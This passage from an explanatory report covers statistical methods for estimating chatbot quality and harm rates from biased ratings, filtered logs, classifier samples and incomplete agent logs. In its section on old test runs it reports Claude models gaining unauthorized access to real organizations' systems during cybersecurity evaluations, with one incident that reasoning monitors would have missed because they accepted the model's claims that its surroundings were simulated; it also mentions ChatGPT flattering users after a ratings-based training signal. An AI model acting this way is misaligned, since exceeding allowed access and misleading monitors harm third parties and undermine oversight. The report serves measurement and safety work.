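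| Like | 73% |
| Love | 94% |

These figures are users' own estimates of their habits. In the same survey, 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

Dissatisfied chatbot users often send no feedback either. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when an answer disappoints them. Many reword the request. Others start a new conversation, try a rival chatbot, or accept a poor answer and fix it themselves. The five less experienced users tended to give up, and most hadn't known they could give feedback.

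*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) found the same lack of awareness in a survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of the 78 who had never sent feedback through ChatGPT's buttons or forms, 27 didn't know they could. Daily users were the most likely to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, so the ratings may overrepresent people who like the product enough to keep using it. At Google, developers who stopped using the assistant had written somewhat more negative messages beforehand, but the correlation was weak.

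The design of the feedback form also affects which opinions reach the company. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that 8 had no feedback form. The others nearly always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some asked for both on their website but only for negative feedback in their phone app. If users of such a product moved from the website to the app, its share of negative ratings would rise even if its answers stayed the same.

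Thumbs ratings also capture some kinds of failure better than others. Frik and colleagues gave 13 eBay users an imaginary problem with an AI feature and watched them try to report it. Some of those given a serious problem skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for a reporting link or customer support. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, social and ethical concerns were the least common motive for written feedback. Thumbs ratings may therefore overstate how often a chatbot gives unhelpful answers and understate how often it gives dangerous ones.

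### How a tiny correlation causes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error in an average of whichever cases people happened to record. For a chatbot, let f be the share of answers that users rate, and let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome across all answers. Let ρ be the correlation, again across all answers, between the outcome and whether a user rated it. Then

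average among rated answers − average among all answers = ρ × σ × √((1 − f) / f).

With R = 1 for a rated answer and Y = 1 for a failure, the failure rate among rated answers is E(RY) / E(R). Subtracting the true failure rate, E(Y), gives the covariance of R and Y divided by f. That covariance equals ρσ√(f(1 − f)).

Suppose users rate 1% of answers, 10% of all answers are failures, and ρ is 0.02. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 10%, σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The error is then 0.02 × 0.3 × √99, or about 0.06, so the failure rate among rated answers is about 16% instead of 10%.

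A small difference in how often users rate failures and other answers is enough to produce a correlation of 0.02. In this example, they rate 1.6% of the failures and 0.93% of the other answers. A difference that small would be hard to rule out for any feedback button.

A random sample of 25 truthful ratings would typically be wrong by about 6 points too, since its standard error is 0.3 / √25 = 0.06. Meng calls 25 the effective sample size in this case, and the general formula is roughly f / ((1 − f)ρ²). The formula includes f, the share of answers that users rate, but not the number of ratings. A million ratings out of 100 million answers are therefore about as accurate as 25 random ones, and so are ten million ratings out of a billion answers.

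Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his support only as accurately as a random sample of about 400.

Collecting more ratings may not help. If the chatbot company made its button more prominent and all users rated four times as often, f would rise to 4%. Failures would still be 1.7 times as likely as other answers to get a rating, so the ratings would still show a 16% failure rate. ρ would double to 0.04. To reduce the error, the company has to bring the response rates for failures and other answers closer together. The same is true of other volunteered judgments, such as votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers.

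Like the reporting probabilities, ρ has to come from outside the data. Meng suggests borrowing a value from similar data whose true result later became known, as happens after an election. To do this, a chatbot company would need to measure quality independently at least once, and the borrowed value might not hold after the company changed its product or feedback form.

### Reweighting by topic

The chatbot company in the survey example, which weighted business and free customers by their shares of all uses, was using post-stratification. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, apply the same method to thumbs ratings, using topics as the groups:

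1. Software converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar requests into topics.
2. For each topic, a statistical model estimates the share of answers that users rate and the share of those ratings that are positive. It fits all topics together, which pulls the estimates for topics with few ratings toward the overall average.
3. The analyst weights each topic's estimated quality by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings.

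This works if, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. Suppose a chatbot receives 8,000 writing tasks and 2,000 coding tasks. It handles 90% of the writing and 60% of the coding well, or 84% overall. Satisfied users rate 1% of the writing answers and 5% of the coding answers.

| | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 72 | 60 |
| Thumbs down if dissatisfied users respond equally often | 8 | 40 |
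| Thumbs down if dissatisfied users respond five times as often | 40 | 200 |

If satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic respond at the same rate, 132 of the 180 ratings (73%) are positive. This is below the true 84% because coding supplies more than half the ratings but only a fifth of the tasks, and reweighting by topic corrects it. If dissatisfied users respond five times as often, the unweighted share of positive ratings falls to 35%. Reweighting raises it only to 56%, because complaints are still overrepresented within each topic.

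Morandi and Viswanathan recognize that satisfaction may affect whether users respond. Among users with a password problem, for example, frustrated users may respond more readily than satisfied ones. The researchers therefore also tested models that give satisfied and dissatisfied users separate response rates.

### Why the same ratings fit several answers

Separate response rates make the model more realistic but leave it with too many unknowns. Suppose that one topic has 1,000 conversations, with 20 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. All three rows of this table predict exactly those ratings:

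| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 20% |

The company observes two numbers for the topic, the thumbs up and the thumbs down, but it has three unknowns, so the numbers can't determine the quality of the answers. Adding topics doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds two more numbers and three more unknowns.

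The company could calculate the share of satisfied users if it knew from another source how often they respond. If they respond 4% of the time, the 20 thumbs up imply 500 satisfied users, or 50%. The result depends heavily on the response rate, since a rate of 2.5% would imply 80%.

In a Bayesian model, such knowledge is a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the analyst sees the data. Morandi and Viswanathan gave their "informed" model one prior that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and another that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with a fairly wide margin around each figure. They added no outside knowledge about quality itself.

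### How well the correction worked

Morandi and Viswanathan needed data of known quality to test their models, so they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They counted scores of 7 or more as satisfactory, which gave a true satisfaction rate of 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated user ratings. In each of 18 topics, satisfied users had a 2% to 12% chance of responding. For dissatisfied users, that chance was multiplied by a random factor between 1 and a set maximum.

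The table shows how far the main estimates were from the true rate, in percentage points:

| Maximum factor | Plain mean | Topic reweighting | Separate response rates, weak priors | Separate response rates, informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract says the plain mean was off by 25 to 43 points, but the errors in its detailed results start at 2.5, so the 25 looks like a misplaced decimal point. At a maximum factor of 10, the four models without informed priors were off by 22 to 33 points. The informed model's error was between 4 and 13 points at every setting.

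That is a large improvement when dissatisfied users respond much more often. When they don't, the informed model is the least accurate, because it corrects for a bias that isn't there. Guessing 50% without any data would have been off by 12.5 points, about as much as the informed model at the top and bottom of the table. The simulation used only one true rate, which was fairly close to 50%. A chatbot that satisfied 90% of its users would be a harder test.

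The informed model also relied on unusually good outside information. Its prior for satisfied users was centered on 7%, exactly the average response rate in the simulation. A real company would have to estimate that figure.

Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times at a maximum factor of 10, and the informed model's 95% interval contained the true rate every time. Topic reweighting gave much narrower intervals, but none of them contained the true rate. The informed model's intervals were typically 40 points wide. About 23 randomly sampled, truthful ratings would give an interval of that width, and the simulation supplied about 1,700 ratings. A company could hardly use such an estimate to tell whether an update had improved its chatbot.

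Real ratings would probably be harder to correct, for several reasons:

- Simulated users rated 16.7% of answers, nearly 30 times the share at Google. With fewer ratings, the intervals would be even wider.
- The clustering software couldn't assign 49% of the answers to a topic, so the researchers dropped them. If a company did the same, its estimate would leave out half its conversations, and unusual requests may well be the ones that go wrong.
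- Simulated users always rated truthfully. In two product surveys, *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) found that many people who left negative comments were satisfied overall, perhaps because they hoped the company would fix a particular problem.

Users can also approve of bad answers. Frik and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI said an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI named a training signal based partly on thumbs ratings as one of the causes. Correcting for missing ratings would not reveal that kind of error.

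It is also unclear how a company would find the right priors. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest calculating them from the thumbs counts, assuming that about half of all answers are satisfactory. They argue that the result changes little if the true share is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. Yet for the one commercial product they mention, the estimated quality was 34% from the ratings and 83% after correction, which is above that range.

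If 5% of answers get a thumbs up and 10% a thumbs down, a quality of 50% would mean that dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond as satisfied users. A quality of 83% would mean they are nearly ten times as likely. The commercial example is not independent evidence for the method, because it comes from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the paper gives no separate measurement to support the 83%.

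### Asking a random sample

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking users about randomly chosen answers. Marlin and colleagues tried this with music, asking each listener to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. These songs received far fewer four- and five-star ratings than the songs the same listeners had chosen to rate in normal use.

In this case, volunteered ratings made the product look better than it was, the opposite of what happens when a chatbot attracts mostly complaints. One reason is that listeners could adjust the service to play music they liked. When a listener had rated the same song both voluntarily and as part of the random sample, the two ratings usually agreed, so the gap came mainly from which songs people had chosen to rate. Although the study picked songs at random, listeners joined it by clicking a link, so they weren't a random sample.

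Anthropic, which also collects thumbs ratings, sometimes asks users of its coding assistant Claude Code how a session is going. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, users can set the probability that the question appears, dismiss it, or turn it off. Anthropic may then separately ask permission to read the session's transcript. If users with confidential work refuse more often, Anthropic will know less about why their sessions went badly.

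Even when a company chooses at random which users to ask for a rating, those users decide whether to answer. *USM* (2024), a study of surveys shown to people watching online videos, found that some viewers were much more willing to answer than others. The researchers trained a model to predict each viewer's chance of answering and used the predictions for inverse probability weighting. This corrects only for differences captured in the model's inputs, such as how active a viewer is.

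### Following up those who don't answer

To learn about the people who don't answer, a company can pick some of them at random and try harder to reach them. Suppose it asks about 2,000 random conversations and gets 400 replies, 100 of them from dissatisfied users. The dissatisfaction rate among the replies is 25%, but the worst-case bounds for all 2,000 conversations run from 5%, if all the users who didn't reply were satisfied, to 85%, if they were all dissatisfied.

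The company then emails 200 of the 1,600 silent users, chosen at random, and offers a small payment for a reply. If all 200 reply and 16 are dissatisfied, each reply represents eight silent users. The estimate becomes (100 + 16 × 8) / 2,000, or 11.4%, less than half the original figure. If only 150 reply and 12 are dissatisfied, the bounds are 9.8% and 29.8%, before allowing for sampling error. This range is still wide, but it is a quarter of its former width and requires no assumptions about the 50 people who did not reply.

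An easier check is to compare eager respondents with reluctant ones, on the assumption that reluctant respondents resemble people who never answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) made this comparison in a survey of AI chat users recruited mostly through Reddit and professional networks. People who finished the survey gave ChatGPT an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for those who stopped partway. Early respondents gave it 3.8 and late ones 3.6. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 20 of the people who stopped partway had rated ChatGPT, so the first comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Neither comparison included people who ignored the survey.

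If a company can't reach its silent users, it can have reviewers judge a random sample of conversations. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend such a sample as a check on their model. It could also replace the model, since 400 randomly chosen conversations would be enough to estimate a true rate of 62.5% to within about 5 points. But reviewers would judge the quality of the answers, which may differ from users' satisfaction.

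## Failure rates drawn from filtered conversation logs

A chatbot company can look for harmful conversations in its own logs instead of relying on ratings. But the logs don't include every conversation, and people can read only a small part of the logs, which software usually selects.

### What removes a conversation before the count

Anthropic sets out what it keeps from consumers in *How long do you store my data?* and from businesses in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Its rules illustrate the main filters:

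| Filter | What happens | Does removal plausibly depend on harm? |
|---|---|---|
| User deletes the chat | It leaves Anthropic's storage within 30 days | Yes. Someone may delete a chat about a crisis out of shame, or keep it as evidence |
| User chooses an incognito chat | Anthropic doesn't use it to improve its models | Yes. People may choose this mode for their most private problems |
| User opts out of model training | The chat stays out of the training data, which Anthropic may keep for up to five years | Probably, if people with sensitive chats opt out more often |
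| Business uses Claude through its own software | Anthropic deletes the data within 30 days, or sooner if the contract requires it | Yes, because businesses use Claude for different tasks |
| Retention period ends | Ordinary chats disappear, while rated chats stay for five years and flagged ones for up to two | Age alone doesn't depend on harm, but the exceptions do |
| Classifier doesn't flag the chat | Nobody reviews it | Yes, by design |

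Deletion makes the data missing not at random (MNAR), since users often delete a conversation because of what it contains. The bias may be small. If users delete 20% of harmful conversations and 5% of the rest, a true harm rate of 0.14% appears as 0.12% in the remaining logs. But nobody can check those deletion rates afterwards, and worst-case bounds are too wide to be much use for rare harms. If 1% of conversations are gone and 0.14% of the others are harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.14% to 1.14%.

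Inverse probability weighting can't correct for the exclusion of business customers, even though the company knows who they are, because the filtered logs contain none of their conversations to weight. A harm rate calculated from consumer chats is therefore weak evidence of the rate in a companion app or a coding tool that another business has built on the same model.

Retention rules can also differ between models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable class of models for 30 days on every platform, while its other models remain under the earlier terms. A difference in harm rates between models' stored logs could therefore reflect a difference in customers.

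### OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* relied on a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) for its national self-harm estimate. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million weekly users.

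OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure isn't directly comparable to the share of users, because it includes implicit signs and the user figure doesn't. Both figures describe what users wrote, and ChatGPT may have answered well, so neither is a failure rate.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of sensitive conversations, consulted outside mental health experts about them, and used a detection system to find matching conversations in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that, because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

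The size of this effect depends on the system's recall, the share of true cases that it flags, and on its false alarm rate, the share of other users that it flags by mistake. The true share of users is

(flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate).

OpenAI's announcement gives neither rate, and it doesn't say whether 0.15% is the flagged share or a corrected estimate. If it is the flagged share, the true share could be higher or lower:

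| Recall | False alarms among other users | True share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0.15% |
| 80% | None | 0.19% |
| 80% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.13% |
| 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% |

In the last row, only one in three flagged users has shown signs of suicidal planning, even though the system wrongly flags just one in a thousand users who have shown none.

OpenAI reported a 65% fall in the rate of ChatGPT responses that did not fully meet its standards in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting rate, so the number of such responses is unknown. The pass rates from OpenAI's own tests can't be used to estimate it, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being difficult. Clinicians also often disagreed about what counts as a bad response. Pairs who judged the same responses to mental health conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

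OpenAI's later publications have not updated the 0.15% figure. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new share. OpenAI released its first report on teenage users in October 2026. A Chinese news article about the report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), draws on Reuters reporting and covers how long teenagers use ChatGPT, not how many show signs of suicidal planning. A new figure might not be comparable, since OpenAI expected its definitions and tools to change.

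### Planting conversations to test detection

Outsiders can't read the logs, but they can create conversations that should trigger detection and check whether they do. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's. The testers received no alerts. A system that detected a quarter of such conversations would miss all twelve in a set of twelve only about 3% of the time.

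OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. 凤凰网 reported that Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the tests, said some accounts had been linked for long enough. The nonprofit added that only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations had triggered alerts.

The classifier may have flagged a conversation even if no alert was sent. OpenAI (2025) tells parents that they may receive an alert when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, so a flagged case can stall in review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the messages. If reviewers start with the most alarming cases, the conversations they finish reviewing will be more harmful than the flagged conversations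 as a whole.

Transluce, an AI research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models instead of using logs. It found that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as roleplay about suicide. Because Transluce chose the conversations, it knew exactly how many of each kind the models faced. Its results can't show how often real users have such conversations, but they suggest that a classifier tuned to explicit statements could miss the kind that models still handle badly.

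### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", where a conversation could give the user false beliefs or lead them to leave moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.

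A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The main results were:

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their own values | 0.018% |
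| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions each occurred in between 0.01% and 0.076% of conversations. Vulnerability is a risk factor rather than a failure by Claude. The researchers think the second and third figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who sends a message Claude drafted and later regrets it may never return to say so.

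The overall rates also depend heavily on what people used Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small, and a 95% confidence interval for the 0.076% rate runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. Errors by the two models could affect the estimate much more. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with at least one moderate or severe rating. If it also missed a tenth of the severe belief cases, the true rate would be 0.084%, though it may be better at detecting severe cases than moderate ones. The screening step also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so the study can't be used to estimate disempowerment among those users.

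False alarms could have a larger effect. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe also counts as within one level. If 0.5% of conversations were moderate cases and Opus rated one in ten of them as severe, those errors alone would account for 0.05 percentage points, or about two-thirds of the measured 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

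### A trend from conversations that users rated

The researchers also wanted to know whether disempowerment had become more common since late 2024. Ordinary Claude conversations from that time had already passed their retention period, but Anthropic keeps conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for five years. The researchers therefore sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations, spread over the months from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

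In this sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift toward riskier topics such as relationships explains part of the rise, but the share also rose within those topics.

The trend covers only rated conversations, and people who rate answers are not typical users. Suppose users rate disempowering conversations with probability a and other conversations with probability b. By the odds formula, the odds of disempowerment in this sample could double because disempowerment became about twice as common or because a/b doubled.

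Sharma and colleagues describe one way the share of ratings that concern disempowering conversations could have risen. As models improve, users have fewer plain errors to complain about. Suppose that of 1,000 ratings in a month, 50 concern disempowering conversations, 600 concern plain errors and 350 concern other things, so the disempowering share is 5%. If a better model reduces the ratings about errors to 200, the share rises to 50 out of 600, or 8.3%, even though the number of disempowering conversations has not changed.

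Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or vulnerable people may have started to submit ratings more often. The increase began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. It continued gradually over several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to either model.

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. A company that treated a thumbs up as a sign of success would therefore count many of these conversations as good ones.

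Anthropic could partly check the trend by comparing rated conversations with a random sample from the same recent week, which would give a/b for that week. Applying the result to 2024 would still require assuming that a/b had stayed the same. To track future changes in the rate, a company could classify a random sample every month, keep only the totals, and delete the conversations on schedule.

### Checking conversations that the classifier passed over

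A company can measure how much harm its classifier misses by having reviewers read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag, just as the hospital re-examined a random sample of unflagged scans. Statisticians call this two-stage sampling, because the classifier first sorts all the conversations and reviewers then read some from each group.

Suppose that a company holds a million conversations. Its classifier flags 2,000, and reviewers find that 1,000 of these are harmful. If the company stopped there, it would report a harm rate of 0.1%. Instead, the reviewers also read 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find 2 harmful ones. The estimated total is

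1,000 + (2 / 5,000) × 998,000 ≈ 1,400.

Each unflagged conversation in the sample represents about 200 unflagged conversations. With this weighting, the harm rate is about 0.14%, and the classifier caught about 71% of the harmful conversations.

The estimate is imprecise because each harmful conversation found in the sample of 5,000 counts as 200 in the total. An exact 95% confidence interval for the missed harms runs from about 50 to 1,450, so the total could be between roughly 1,050 and 2,450, and the classifier's recall could be between 41% and 95%. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful conversations in the sample, the upper limit for missed harms would have been about 740.

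Reading more conversations narrows the range, but slowly. If reviewers read 50,000 and found 20 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 1,400, with a range of about 1,240 to 1,620. Focusing on conversations that the classifier nearly flagged can make the estimate more precise if most missed harms are there. It does less to reduce the upper limit, which depends on the much larger group that the classifier labeled safe.

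### When reviewers make mistakes

Those ranges assume that reviewers are always right. The formula used for OpenAI's detection system can correct for their errors if the company applies it separately to the flagged and unflagged groups:

| Harmful conversations that reviewers miss | Harmless conversations that reviewers call harmful | Flagged harms | Unflagged harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
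| None | None | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 20% | None | 1,250 | 500 | 1,750 |
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 1,250 | 250 | 1,500 |
| None | 1 in 2,500 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Correcting for harms that reviewers miss raises the total proportionally. Correcting for their false alarms hardly changes the estimate for the flagged group but can reduce the estimate for the unflagged group to zero. In the last row, reviewers would be expected to mislabel two of 5,000 harmless conversations as harmful, so the classifier may have missed no harmful ones. The corrected totals also have sampling error, so their ranges are at least as wide as before.

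False alarms take little work to check in this example, because a second reviewer needs to reread only two unflagged conversations. The company could measure how often reviewers miss harm by mixing in conversations it already knows to be harmful. It could also have an AI model do the reading, which would allow a much larger sample, but it would then need to check the model's error rates. If the reviewing model misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, the estimate will be too low.

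Two-stage sampling also can't recover conversations that users deleted or that the company never stored, so the estimate of 1,400 applies only to the million conversations in the log.

### Incidents found by searching old test runs

Some failures are found only because someone reviews old records. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching records of its own cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet when it shouldn't have.

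Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The company found all three within a day of starting its investigation. It reached two of the three organizations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the access. If Anthropic had waited for the victims to complain, it might never have counted these incidents.

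The first search was incomplete. In August, while Anthropic was gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, it discovered a set of test runs with internet access that its search had missed. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched far more widely:

| Search | Records searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
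| August | The set that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, in one run |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts | The same four, and no others of similar or worse severity |

In the last search, software selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic published the results in September.

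These numbers don't give a reliable failure rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The larger search covered many records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, where such an incident was much less likely. A meaningful rate would divide the incidents by the number of cybersecurity runs that actually had internet access, which Anthropic hasn't published.

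The wide search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test was also easier than finding new incidents, because the searchers already knew what these four looked like.

A random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would not give a useful estimate of how many incidents the search missed. If reviewers read 5,000 and found nothing, the 95% upper limit would still be about 350,000 missed incidents. Two-stage sampling works for harms that occur once in a few thousand records, but not for events this rare. A more useful check would be to plant altered copies of the known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

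Using Claude as the reviewer carries a risk because the chance of detecting a failure can depend on how the model explains it. In separate tests, Anthropic found that monitors designed to read a model's reasoning would have missed one of the four incidents because they accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. The wide search did find that incident.

Anthropic could search for these incidents only because it had kept the records. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as it does with most business data, it would have lost the records of the January incident and the earliest of the other three, from April, before the July search began. A company that deletes its test records, or never searches them, would have no such incidents to report, no matter how its models had behaved.

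## Counting agent actions that no log recorded

A search of old test runs can't find an action that no software recorded. AI agents act through tool calls, such as sending an email or changing a customer's order, and several programs may each keep a log of these calls. The logs can lose entries, for example when a server crashes or a connection fails. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals, uses the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them.

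### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

Many logging systems use a hash chain to detect tampering. Each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But if a crash erases the newest entries, the remaining links are still correct, so the chain passes inspection.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes. After the restart, the chain of records is shorter but still valid, and an auditor finds no trace of the refund. Shaw produced the same kind of loss in a system that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. With the database set to confirm each record before saving it to disk, crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that had already reached the client, but every chain still passed verification.

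Without that shortcut, the log kept every decision that a client received across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault. The safer setting is slower because each customer's decisions must be saved one at a time. The log could also overcount actions. About 3.6% of decisions reached the client after it had stopped waiting, so an auditor can't assume that a recorded action took place.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that checking signatures and hash chains can't establish that a log is complete. If an action was never logged, the log is identical to one from a world in which the action never happened, so any check of the log alone gives the same result in both cases. In Zhao's example, a signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The discrepancy, which only the gateway's record reveals, could mean that the log lost an entry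 or that a person used the account.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) acknowledges this limit. It describes a recorder that detected every altered, deleted or reordered entry in the paper's tests, but it calls completeness an "explicit non-goal".

If one reliable counter numbers every action, an auditor can look for missing numbers in the log. Capture-recapture is for systems where several programs act without shared numbering.

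### Estimating the total from two lists

Suppose that an agent took N actions. One log contains n₁ of them, another contains n₂, and m appear in both. If the second log is equally likely to contain an action whether or not the first does, its share of the first log's actions should be about the same as its share of all actions:

m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, so N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

If one log has 100 entries, another has 80, and 40 actions appear in both, then the second log contains 40% of the first log's actions. Its 80 entries should therefore be about 40% of all actions, so the total should be about 200. The two logs together contain 140 different actions, so about 60 are missing from both.

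This formula tends to overestimate the total in small samples and gives no answer if the logs share nothing. Chapman's version reduces both problems:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

Here it gives 101 × 81 / 41 − 1, or about 198, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 166 to 231. The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- Both logs cover the same set of actions.
- The analyst correctly matches the entries that describe the same action.
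- Getting into one log doesn't change an action's chance of getting into the other.
- At least one of the logs is equally likely to record every action.

### Lists that catch the same events

The last two assumptions often fail, because whatever makes an event easy for one list to record usually makes it easy for the other. Suppose that 100 prominent and 300 obscure events occur. Each list records 80% of the prominent events and 10% of the obscure ones, and neither list copies from the other.

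| | True number | List 1 | List 2 | Both lists | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Obscure | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 300 |
| All events | 400 | 110 | 110 | 67 | 181 |

Analyzing the lists together gives an estimate of 181 events, less than half the true number. The overlap is large because both lists are more likely to include prominent events, but under the formula a large overlap implies that the lists are nearly complete. Estimating prominent and obscure events separately gives the right total, though an analyst can do this only by knowing which events are prominent. Because only three obscure events appear on both lists, a real estimate for that group would also be very uncertain.

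The odds ratio θ measures how strongly the lists depend on each other. It is the odds of being in list 2 for events in list 1, divided by the same odds for events not in list 1. Then

events missed by both = θ × (only in list 1) × (only in list 2) / (in both).

Independence means θ = 1. In the example with 100 and 80 entries, the number missed is 60θ, so the total is 200 if θ is 1, 260 if it is 2 and 320 if it is 3. All three totals fit the same lists. Lum and Ball (2015) explain in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that two lists give three counts, while the model has four unknowns. The total is therefore not identified unless θ comes from another source.

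Lum and Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), applied this to killings by US police. The government's Bureau of Justice Statistics had compared two official lists covering eight years and, assuming they were independent, estimated 7,427 killings. But 26 states relied only on the media to find cases for one list, and a killing that made the news was probably also more likely to be on the other. According to HRDAG's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, the lists may also have shared a data source.

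Lum and Ball looked for a plausible θ in data from five countries with three or more lists of killings. Depending on the country, 68% to 93% of the pairs of lists tended to record the same deaths. When they applied similar dependence to the US lists, the estimate rose to about 10,000, which corresponds to a θ of about 2.4. The bureau's estimate would then have included fewer than half of the killings missing from both lists.

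### A test against a known count

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture in five studies, registering the main methods and success criteria in advance. In the first four, AI agents worked through queues of tickets, mostly about customers' orders or computer infrastructure. Three records covered their work:

- a trace kept by the agent's own software
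- the log of a gateway that handled its tool calls
- a comparison showing what had changed in the system by the end of the shift, including any mail sent.

A separate ledger counted every action, so Theodoro knew the true total. The logs were complete, and Theodoro simulated losses by deleting entries afterwards.

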